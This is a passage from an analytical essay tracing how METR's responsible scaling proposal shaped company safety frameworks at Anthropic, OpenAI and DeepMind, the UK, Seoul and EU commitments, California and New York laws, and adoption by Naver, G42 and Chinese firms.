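METR's 2023 post partly supports him. It suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals were racing ahead. A company could continue if it thought the risks from those rivals were unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. METR would hardly have suggested this if the main point had been to make careful companies stop on their own.

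Pausing was more prominent in the post than Karnofsky's summary implies. METR asked whether each company was prepared to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and thought some abilities might justify an indefinite pause. The idea's appeal to people who wanted a moratorium also depended on companies halting when tests found danger. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought pausing was the main point, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic encouraged that impression.

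The goals show that METR and Karnofsky were trying to change what companies did as well as supply ideas, but not that they succeeded. Karnofsky's account of how he set the targets is more helpful. He says he derived them from what would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would push back on whatever they couldn't achieve. So the proposal's ambition came from outside the companies, and at least one company accepted much of it.

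### What Anthropic took from METR

In its policy, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach.

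One part of the policy is clearer evidence of ARC's work than Anthropic's thanks, since companies often give thanks generously. Under Anthropic's "AI safety levels", or ASLs, a model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as an average success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. Anthropic developed these tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, who had already tested GPT-4 for the same ability. Without their help, Anthropic would probably not have written a similar threshold.

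Anthropic drew other parts of its policy from elsewhere. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. METR's outline has no such levels. Anthropic noted that the germs at the top biosafety level exist, whereas nobody had yet built an AI system that belonged at the higher ASLs. It therefore defined only the levels up to ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. For its security measures, it consulted the team working on a forthcoming report from the research organisation RAND. It also compared the policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

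Anthropic was already doing much of what it promised for its existing models. The ASL-2 measures, such as publishing a description of each model and giving users a way to report problems, overlapped heavily with its July promises to the White House. The main additions were the ASL-3 requirements and the promise to pause, which Anthropic expected to become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic's escape clause was also narrower than the one METR proposed a week later. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help defend against it, and only after consulting governments. Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them, but the 2023 clause was stricter. A company that cared only about its own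 freedom would have preferred METR's version.

This is strong evidence that METR changed the content of Anthropic's policy. METR probably affected the date too, since Anthropic could work from a framework that ARC Evals was already developing. The evidence that Anthropic would not have published a policy without METR is weaker. Anthropic's founders were already worried about catastrophic risk, and the British government was about to ask companies for such policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to that government, Anthropic said it had published its policy because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. It could have wanted that without METR, though it might have struggled to say what the other developers should adopt.

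### What OpenAI already had

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team under Aleksander Madry that would test models for severe risks and write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework. The decision to write a policy came before the November crisis in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, so the crisis can't explain that decision.

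OpenAI gave other organisations little credit. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, recognises them in a single sentence for "contributing to action in this space too", for example by publishing responsible scaling policies. That sentence links to METR's post. Twelve days earlier, Madry had told a US Senate forum that the framework distilled OpenAI's own latest lessons.

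OpenAI also avoided METR's name for such policies, explaining that a model's abilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example because of better algorithms. But METR had said that it meant "scaling" broadly, to include improvements in training methods and tools, so the two organisations disagreed more about the word than about which models to cover. The surviving copy of OpenAI's explanation may be a later revision, because it already uses the name "Preparedness Framework".

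By May 2026, OpenAI was more forthcoming. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR", along with industry practice and risk-management standards. Neither account is entirely reliable. In 2023, OpenAI may not have wanted to appear to be following Anthropic, its closest rival. It wrote the 2026 document to show that it was complying with Californian and European rules, and a connection with an independent evaluator would look good to a regulator. The 2026 credit also concerns OpenAI's approach in general, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI's staff were reading in 2023.

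OpenAI did have its own process to build on, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI said that the board shared some features with responsible scaling policies, including an emphasis on adversarial testing. However, the board decided only whether to release a model, not whether to train it.

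The framework of December 2023 went further and covered all five parts of METR's outline:

| Part | METR's outline | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Safety levels, defined up to ASL-3 | Four grades, from low to critical, in each of four categories of risk |
| Protections | Measures needed to contain the risk | Security and deployment measures for each level | Safeguards that bring a model's grade down, and tighter security from "high" upwards |
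| Evaluation | Tests that catch early warning signs | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Continual, including whenever effective compute more than doubles |
| Response | Pause if protections can't keep up | Pause training or delay release | With safeguards in place, release nothing above "medium" and develop nothing further above "high" |
| Accountability | Outside checks, and no rushed or hidden changes | Board approves changes after consulting a separate trust | Independent audits, and a board that can reverse executives' decisions |

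The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* likewise found OpenAI's framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. OpenAI's October list of dangers also used ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" and its abbreviation, ARA.

OpenAI departed from METR's approach in several ways. It added persuasion as a category of risk, with a "critical" grade for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It graded each model before and after adding safeguards, so it could still sell a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. It also left out METR's escape clause.

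OpenAI's framework was less specific about its tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized all of them as only illustrative. In the sample results, OpenAI had written "X%" in place of numbers. We might expect this from a company that had settled on the structure of a policy before working out how to apply it, and the structure is the part that METR had published.

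### Google DeepMind and the two summits

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy and in the same month as the Seoul summit. The Federation of American Scientists reports that DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection had already published documents on "Responsible Capability Scaling" before the British summit of November 2023, after the British government asked developers about their policies.

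DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". To set them, according to version 3.0 of its policy as quoted by METR, the company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. METR's 2023 post gave examples of dangerous abilities but no procedure for finding them, so the procedure appears to be DeepMind's addition. By version 3.0, the policy also covered manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend).

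DeepMind's framework uses METR's basic arrangement, in which reaching a capability threshold calls for stronger safeguards. But by May 2024 DeepMind could have taken the idea from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI or British officials, and we can't tell which from the resemblance. The dates suggest that summits and rival companies mattered more than any direct persuasion by METR.

### Would the companies have published something similar anyway?

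There is a good argument that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have adopted capability-threshold policies without METR. OpenAI was testing models for weapons, hacking and replication abilities before METR published anything, and managers who pay for such tests will sooner or later want to know which result should stop a launch. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft had already reached that stage. Other industries offered plenty of examples to follow in writing a policy. Software security teams commonly grade flaws from low to critical, the same words OpenAI used for its risks. Then the British government asked for policies, and a company that arrived at the summit without one would have looked careless beside Anthropic. On this argument, METR brought the policies forward by a few months at most and influenced some of the wording.

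This is fairly convincing on whether the companies would have published a policy, but less convincing on what the policy would have contained.

OpenAI's earlier arrangements did not cover the development of dangerous models. A company that controls only releases can keep training a model it considers too dangerous to sell, and somebody may steal it. METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy both dealt with this by requiring a halt to further development. Three months later, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its risk stayed above "high" with safeguards in place. OpenAI might have thought of this independently, but by then it had two published examples to follow and had linked to one of them.

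Ordinary risk management would also have produced a different document. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the US government's framework for managing AI risk asks organisations to state how much risk they will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so. A nuclear regulator might set a maximum chance of a serious accident per year, but these companies listed things that a model must not be able to do without certain safeguards, as METR had suggested. (METR's approach was easier to follow, since nobody knew how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

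Cohere's later policy, which has no capability thresholds, may be closer to what companies would have written without the AI safety community. According to METR's summary, it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Those are sensible concerns for a company that sells software to businesses. But Cohere's customer base alone may explain the choice, so the policy is only weak evidence of what OpenAI or DeepMind would have done without that community.

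The British request is not entirely independent of METR either. When METR said it had been consulting several parties, it cited remarks by Donelan, among others. If those consultations helped put responsible scaling on the British agenda, METR had some indirect influence on whether and when OpenAI and DeepMind responded. The note doesn't establish that, because it gives no details of who spoke to whom, and British officials may have got the idea from Anthropic or worked it out themselves.

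METR's influence on content was also uneven. Autonomous replication, the danger in which ARC Evals specialised, was prominent in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans in 2023. By December 2025, METR's comparison listed it among the dangers that only some companies evaluated, and it no longer appeared in METR's summary of the main threats in either company's policy. Both companies still used thresholds, but now applied them to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research.

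## How company policies became summit pledges and law

A month after METR published its proposal, British officials included much of it in government guidance. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The companies did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), and the government released its guidance the same day.

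The UK government's guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists nine kinds of practice. Six cover what many companies had already promised in July, such as testing models and guarding them against theft. The first practice listed is "responsible capability scaling", which adds a word to METR's term "responsible scaling". It follows METR's outline closely, including preparing for a pause and letting outsiders check.

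Some of the wording shows where the content came from. The officials wanted companies to test for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term that ARC Evals used. Few people used it in 2023, so the officials very probably took it from ARC Evals or from a company that had worked with ARC Evals. They also recommended "buffer" thresholds, set low enough to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic had already set such thresholds in its policy.

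The guidance has no named authors. The officials said they had worked with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio reviewed a companion paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), but so did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions of catastrophe. The reviewers only supplied comments. Christiano therefore had access to British officials that autumn, but his review of the companion paper doesn't show that he influenced the guidance.

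METR had wanted commitments, but the officials offered a list of options and said they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". They also said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. This was generous, because only Anthropic had published a full policy of the kind, though other companies had described related practices. The claim may have helped the idea spread by making it sound established.

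No law obliged companies to answer Donelan, so her request was at most a mild form of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure.

### Seoul: a pledge with a deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised more than the British guidance had suggested. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI governance documents, each signatory would:

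1. assess the risks of its most advanced models
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
3. explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds
4. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so

It would also publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

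The last step turned the British advice to prepare for a pause into a promise to stop. However, the pledge is looser about thresholds than METR's proposal. Companies can base them on a model's capabilities, but also on risk estimates, safeguards, where they deploy the model, or "other relevant risk factors". Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA could therefore publish policies without capability thresholds and still say they had kept the pledge. The pledge also doesn't require outside checks, only that companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

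The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge without naming anyone who wrote it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the pledge's inspiration to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. By then, officials could learn about METR's idea from companies without dealing with METR itself.

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes praise from Bengio and from Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI. In it, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, also welcomed the agreement to set out "red lines" and credited Britain and South Korea with leadership. All three could have said this whether or not they had helped to write the pledge.

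Dan Hendrycks is a more informative case because he belonged to the AI safety community and also had a role at an AI company. He directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, but he spoke that day as safety adviser to xAI.

The companies understood the pledge differently. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared it to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had already adopted. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was encouraged that industry was paying more attention to misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. These are not the severe risks that the pledge describes, and the policy Cohere later published was about risks of the kind Gomez listed. He may have signed a document whose main concern he didn't share.

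Still, the pledge seems to have produced policies. Only three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had one beforehand. Seven of the other thirteen have since published one, according to METR's list of published policies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi are not on the list. Magic and NVIDIA, two of the four companies that signed later, are also on it, so all twelve companies listed have signed the pledge.

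This fits the supply view well. Companies that had ignored METR's proposal for months published a policy once two governments had set a deadline and rival companies had accepted it. Competition probably mattered too. But companies that already intended to write a policy had more reason to sign, so some of the seven might have published one even if they hadn't signed in Seoul.

### Researchers write the European code

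The European Union added the idea to a law it was already drafting. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, pressed legislators to add some. Member states included such rules in the common position they agreed in December 2022.

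That timing supports the causal view. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, when governments had already negotiated nearly all of their text, so public excitement about ChatGPT can't explain why the subject came up, though it may well explain why the subject stayed in the act. During 2023, OpenAI and other large developers lobbied for lighter rules, and France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for the largest models with self-regulation. The AI Now Institute and other critics of the industry urged legislators to keep these models in the act, so on this question people from AI ethics and AI safety wanted much the same thing. The final act kept binding duties for models with "systemic risk" but left most of the detail to a code of practice.

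Independent experts, whom the European Commission selected through an open call, then drafted the code and led its four working groups. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that Bengio was the best known, and three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera, who had worked with Bengio on the first international scientific report on AI safety. Members of the research community held the kind of post that Haas had in mind more openly here than anywhere else in this history.

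Companies could comment on the code in the working groups like everyone else, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs, beginning on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) observed that by the second draft, the code included a commitment to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", the European name for a frontier safety policy.

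The final version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is the most detailed of the official texts. A company has to:

- define tiers of systemic risk in terms of what its models can do, including at least one tier that no model of its own has reached
- describe the safeguards it would need at each tier
- choose "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training, at which it will run extra tests
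- estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far
- record every change to the framework, with reasons

The estimate is an addition to METR's five parts. A company whose best model is at the second of four tiers for help with cyberattacks might estimate a 60% chance of passing that tier within a year. The company then has to explain the assumptions behind that figure, and officials can ask whether the next set of safeguards will be ready in time.

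The code also lets a signatory go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory finds the risks acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

The chairs and vice-chairs could largely decide what a good framework contains, but the Commission and the legislators decided which companies would need one and how many officials would read it. In a joint statement, the experts said they had written the chapter for perhaps 5 to 15 companies. The act, however, presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and hundreds of models may pass that mark within a few years. The experts asked the Commission to revise the threshold, protect whistleblowers and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, but they could not make these changes themselves.

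Companies had a practical reason to sign the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance some other way. IBM and Mistral both signed, though neither had published a policy after Seoul. The code's safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, so IBM may have promised very little by signing. Meta, which did publish a policy after Seoul, did not sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

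METR made compliance even easier by posting a sample framework with headings like the code's, along with French and Chinese versions. This is supplying ideas in the most literal sense, since a company could use the sample as its first draft. The sample might also affect whether a small company adopts a framework at all, if the alternative is to hire a consultant.

### California tries twice

In California, advocates backed two similar bills by state senator Scott Wiener, a year apart. The governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

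The first, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to write it.

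OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. None of the three belongs to the core of the AI safety community, although Cuéllar had praised the Seoul commitments in the UK government's announcement. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about safety and report incidents, and that the state encourage outside assessment and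 protect whistleblowers.

Within weeks, Wiener expanded SB 53 to require large developers to publish a safety framework. Two of the old sponsors backed it, and a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center's political arm. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following the European code or federal arrangements. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

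SB 53 required much less of the companies than the first bill did, and by then most of them had already written the document it called for. This favours the interest view of the law's content, and is what the former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues would have predicted. Advocates were active in both years, so their presence can't explain why only the second bill became law. Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain it well either, because SB 53 also applies to models above a high computing threshold and puts its main duties on developers with large revenues.

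But there might have been no second bill to sign if the advocates had given up after the veto. The expert report may also have mattered. Like the official assessments of the ozone layer, it gave a politician who distrusted the campaigners a source he had chosen himself. There were only two bills, and they differed in several ways, so we can't separate the effect of the report from that of the weaker terms.

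SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, what safeguards it uses, and how it involves third parties in assessing risk. The law does not set the thresholds itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, the law also requires a report within 24 hours of any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The law may therefore reward vague promises. If one company promises to test its models every three months, another promises to test "as appropriate", and neither tests for a year, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

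Many company promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Low scores are unsurprising, since they depend on the raters' judgement and compare a very young field with old ones. But they suggest that a law requires little if it tells companies to have a framework and lets them decide its contents.

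New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Unlike California, New York gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026, when there was still little evidence of how such laws work in practice. The states therefore seem more likely to have imitated and competed with each other than to have learned from each other's results. Competition could play a part because a governor may not want to look harsher on AI companies than California.

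### What survived

The table follows five elements of the original idea through the later texts. It includes SB 1047 to show what California's legislators were willing to pass.

| Element | UK guidance, 2023 | Seoul pledge, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a policy | Requested | Promised by February 2025 | Required, with redactions | Framework goes to the AI Office | Required, on the company's website |
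| Thresholds | Set in advance, using testable signs | Set by the company, not necessarily by capability | Severe harms defined in the bill | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached | Company describes its own |
| Safeguards | Chosen in advance for each threshold | Company explains how it will stay below thresholds | Reasonable care and a means of shutdown | Described for each tier | Company describes its own |
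| Outside audit | Suggested | Company says how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Every year from 2026 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | None required |
| Duty to halt | Prepare to pause | Promise to stop "in the extreme" | No release at unreasonable risk | Proceed only if the company finds risks acceptable | None |

The commitment to publish a safety policy carried over most fully from company policies into summit pledges and law. Thresholds also carried over, but companies were increasingly left to define their own. California dropped the audit requirement and the duty to halt.

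Karnofsky reaches a similar judgement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a requirement to have this general kind of policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or nearly passed. But he doesn't think regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances.

The second half of this is a little too strong. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases and needed only the governor's signature to become law, and signatories of the European code promise not to proceed when they find a risk unacceptable. Karnofsky was also defending Anthropic's decision to drop its own promise to pause, but he was admitting that part of his project failed, which people rarely do to make themselves look good.

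He explains the pattern by saying that, in his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a rule is feasible without slowing the industry down, and that the easiest way to show this is to point to companies that already follow it. In 2023 he had hoped that if political will was strong, governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and add to them. In California, at least, those practices have been closer to the most the state would require.

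If Karnofsky is right, researchers can affect the law without ever speaking to a legislator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of requiring safety frameworks if companies already publish them and a 10% chance if they don't, and that researchers raise the chance that companies publish them from 30% to 90%. The chance of a law then rises from 22% to 46%. This is a causal contribution, but someone who looked only for meetings between researchers and legislators would miss it. Researchers can influence the law this way only through practices that companies are willing to adopt, and few companies were willing to accept binding outside audits.

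### Adopters far from San Francisco

Some companies far from the research community have adopted safety policies, which suggests that companies don't adopt them only because researchers they know have persuaded them. Judging by the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Naver, a South Korean internet company, has had a policy since 2024, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has had one since 2025.

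METR looks for nine elements in each company's policy and finds five in Naver's. The missing elements include thresholds and conditions for halting development. Naver probably adopted its policy because its own government co-hosted the summit at which it signed. Such gaps are not limited to companies from host countries, since the policy of NVIDIA, a Californian company, also has five of the nine elements.

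G42's policy has all nine, like Anthropic's. It sets thresholds for biological and cyber threats. A model meets one of them if it could help someone with only introductory biology develop a biological weapon, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies describe similar novices. G42 could have learned all this from documents on the internet, and it may have wanted foreign partners to trust it. But researchers could still have advised G42 privately despite its location, so its policy isn't clear evidence that companies adopt commitments without their involvement.

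Both companies adopted their policies after the Seoul summit, when they had existing policies to copy and a deadline to meet. Their cases suggest that later adopters don't need close ties to researchers, but don't show whether the first adopter needed them.

The Chinese companies are a harder test, because their government was regulating AI for its own reasons. In August 2023, before METR published its proposal, China began requiring providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers must show, among other things, that a model upholds core socialist values and doesn't discriminate. So Chinese companies would have tested models before release even without AI safety researchers' work, though not for the same things.

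In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use, including by attacking their own systems and checking alignment. They also promised to "define realistic safety risk baselines", as translated in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, which seems loosely similar to setting thresholds. The July 2025 version also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields".

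Some of this content probably came through researchers. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, had welcomed the Seoul pledge, and in July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, proposed a full framework for Chinese developers. The framework sets "yellow lines", past which a model needs more protection, and "red lines", past which its development or release can be stopped. Zhang and colleagues, whom Kingdon would call policy entrepreneurs, are themselves trying to persuade Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies. They present these policies as a way to carry out the first two phases of China's existing emergency law, prevention and monitoring.

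Chinese companies have not published policies of their own. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three that signed the Seoul pledge has released the framework it promised. Yet companies readily joined the state-backed pledge, which suggests that their own government's wishes matter more to them than international conformity.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed the results. This is roughly the reverse of adopting a safety label without the content. A company that wanted only a reputation for safety would have publicised the tests. DeepSeek may have run them because its engineers took the risks seriously, or because an official asked.

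## Why governments took up AI safety in 2023 and stepped back in 2025

Many companies signed safety pledges because a government asked them to, so it matters why governments started asking. At the start of 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had a public body for testing advanced AI models. By November both had announced one, President Biden had ordered developers to report their test results, and the British prime minister had quoted a warning about human extinction in a speech. These events came so close together that almost any of them could appear to have caused the next, but their order rules out some explanations.

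| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking for a pause in AI development |
| April 2023 | Britain sets up a task force on advanced AI |
| 4 May 2023 | White House officials meet the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google |
| 24 May 2023 | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
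| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit |

Signatories of the March letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter got enormous publicity, but no leading company stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. The May statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic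 signed it. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy some months before the statement, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023.

The March letter may still have helped, as part of what Kingdon calls softening up. A politician who had already heard a demand to halt AI development might see a proposal to test AI as moderate.

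### What moved Downing Street

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave his reasons for acting. He quoted the May statement and argued that leaders had to respond when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning of the risks. He said that companies shouldn't be left to judge the safety of their own AI, that only governments could properly assess threats to national security, and that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment.

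So Sunak gave the companies' warnings more weight than the researchers' arguments. The causal view still has some support, since a nonprofit from the research community had collected the signatures on the statement. But the statement came too late to explain much of what Britain did.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting of 24 May, relying on two people who knew about it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety didn't publish that statement until six days later. Perhaps the three men had already signed it and Sunak had seen the text in advance, or perhaps the sources, recalling the meeting more than a year later, merged two memories.

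By the time the statement appeared, Britain had a task force, and the companies had agreed to let officials test models before release. Sunak had also publicly acknowledged an "existential" threat from AI for the first time, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. The statement's publication can't have caused any of this, though he could quote it in October.

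If TIME's account of the meeting is right, the chief executives didn't introduce Sunak to the subject that day either, because he raised it himself. An adviser, a researcher or a newspaper report about the March letter could have interested him in it earlier, but nothing he said in October shows which it was.

The content is easier to explain. Researchers were asking for many things in 2023, including a pause and a licensing system. Sunak chose to have the government test models, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He took the proposal that burdened companies least and suited a country that wanted their investment.

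British officials scaled back even that proposal during negotiations. They first asked for the weights of the companies' models, which would have allowed much deeper tests. The companies refused because other governments would then ask for them too. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake, since they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. According to TIME, they also preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

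Critics nevertheless thought the research community had too much influence in Britain. Politico reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* described complaints from some experts that the government cared too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about present harms. Those complaints are consistent with the summit's agenda, but they don't explain why the government decided to hold it.

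### What moved the White House

The first big American commitments came from meetings between officials and companies. The White House list of attendees at the May meeting includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and the president's chief of staff and national security adviser. Eleven weeks later, those four companies and three others made voluntary commitments.

The companies may not have needed much persuading. Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* reports that the AI company leaders who visited Sunak discussed voluntary measures they were already considering. In Washington, a voluntary pledge suited the president, who could announce it within weeks whereas a law might take years, and the companies, which could help choose the wording. Much less is known about who proposed each promise. The promise to test whether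 models could copy themselves was probably influenced by ARC, which had run that test on GPT-4 before its release. Researchers may therefore have shaped the content of the pledge, but its timing depended on the White House and the companies.

The executive order of October 2023 was a much bigger document, with 150 requirements by the count in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*. Vice President Kamala Harris gave broad reasons for worrying about AI. She included threats to humanity as a whole, but also threats to individuals, communities and institutions, and she singled out disinformation as a danger to democracy. (These remarks appear in a hostile letter from Senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, but they are quotations.)

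The same White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it was already interested in AI before the letters of 2023. Without the safety community, Biden might well have signed an order that dealt mainly with discrimination and privacy. Section 4, which required developers of powerful models to send the government their safety test results, seems the least likely part to have been included without the community.

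### Access, drafting and the decision itself

Many people have tried to show that the research community was behind American policy. Their evidence concerns three claims that are easy to confuse. The evidence is good that members of the community had access to officials, fairly good that some of them helped write policy, and poor that officials decided differently as a result.

Politico found that Open Philanthropy ultimately paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start and had given nearly $3 million for its first fellows in 2022. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come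 directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the focus on extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

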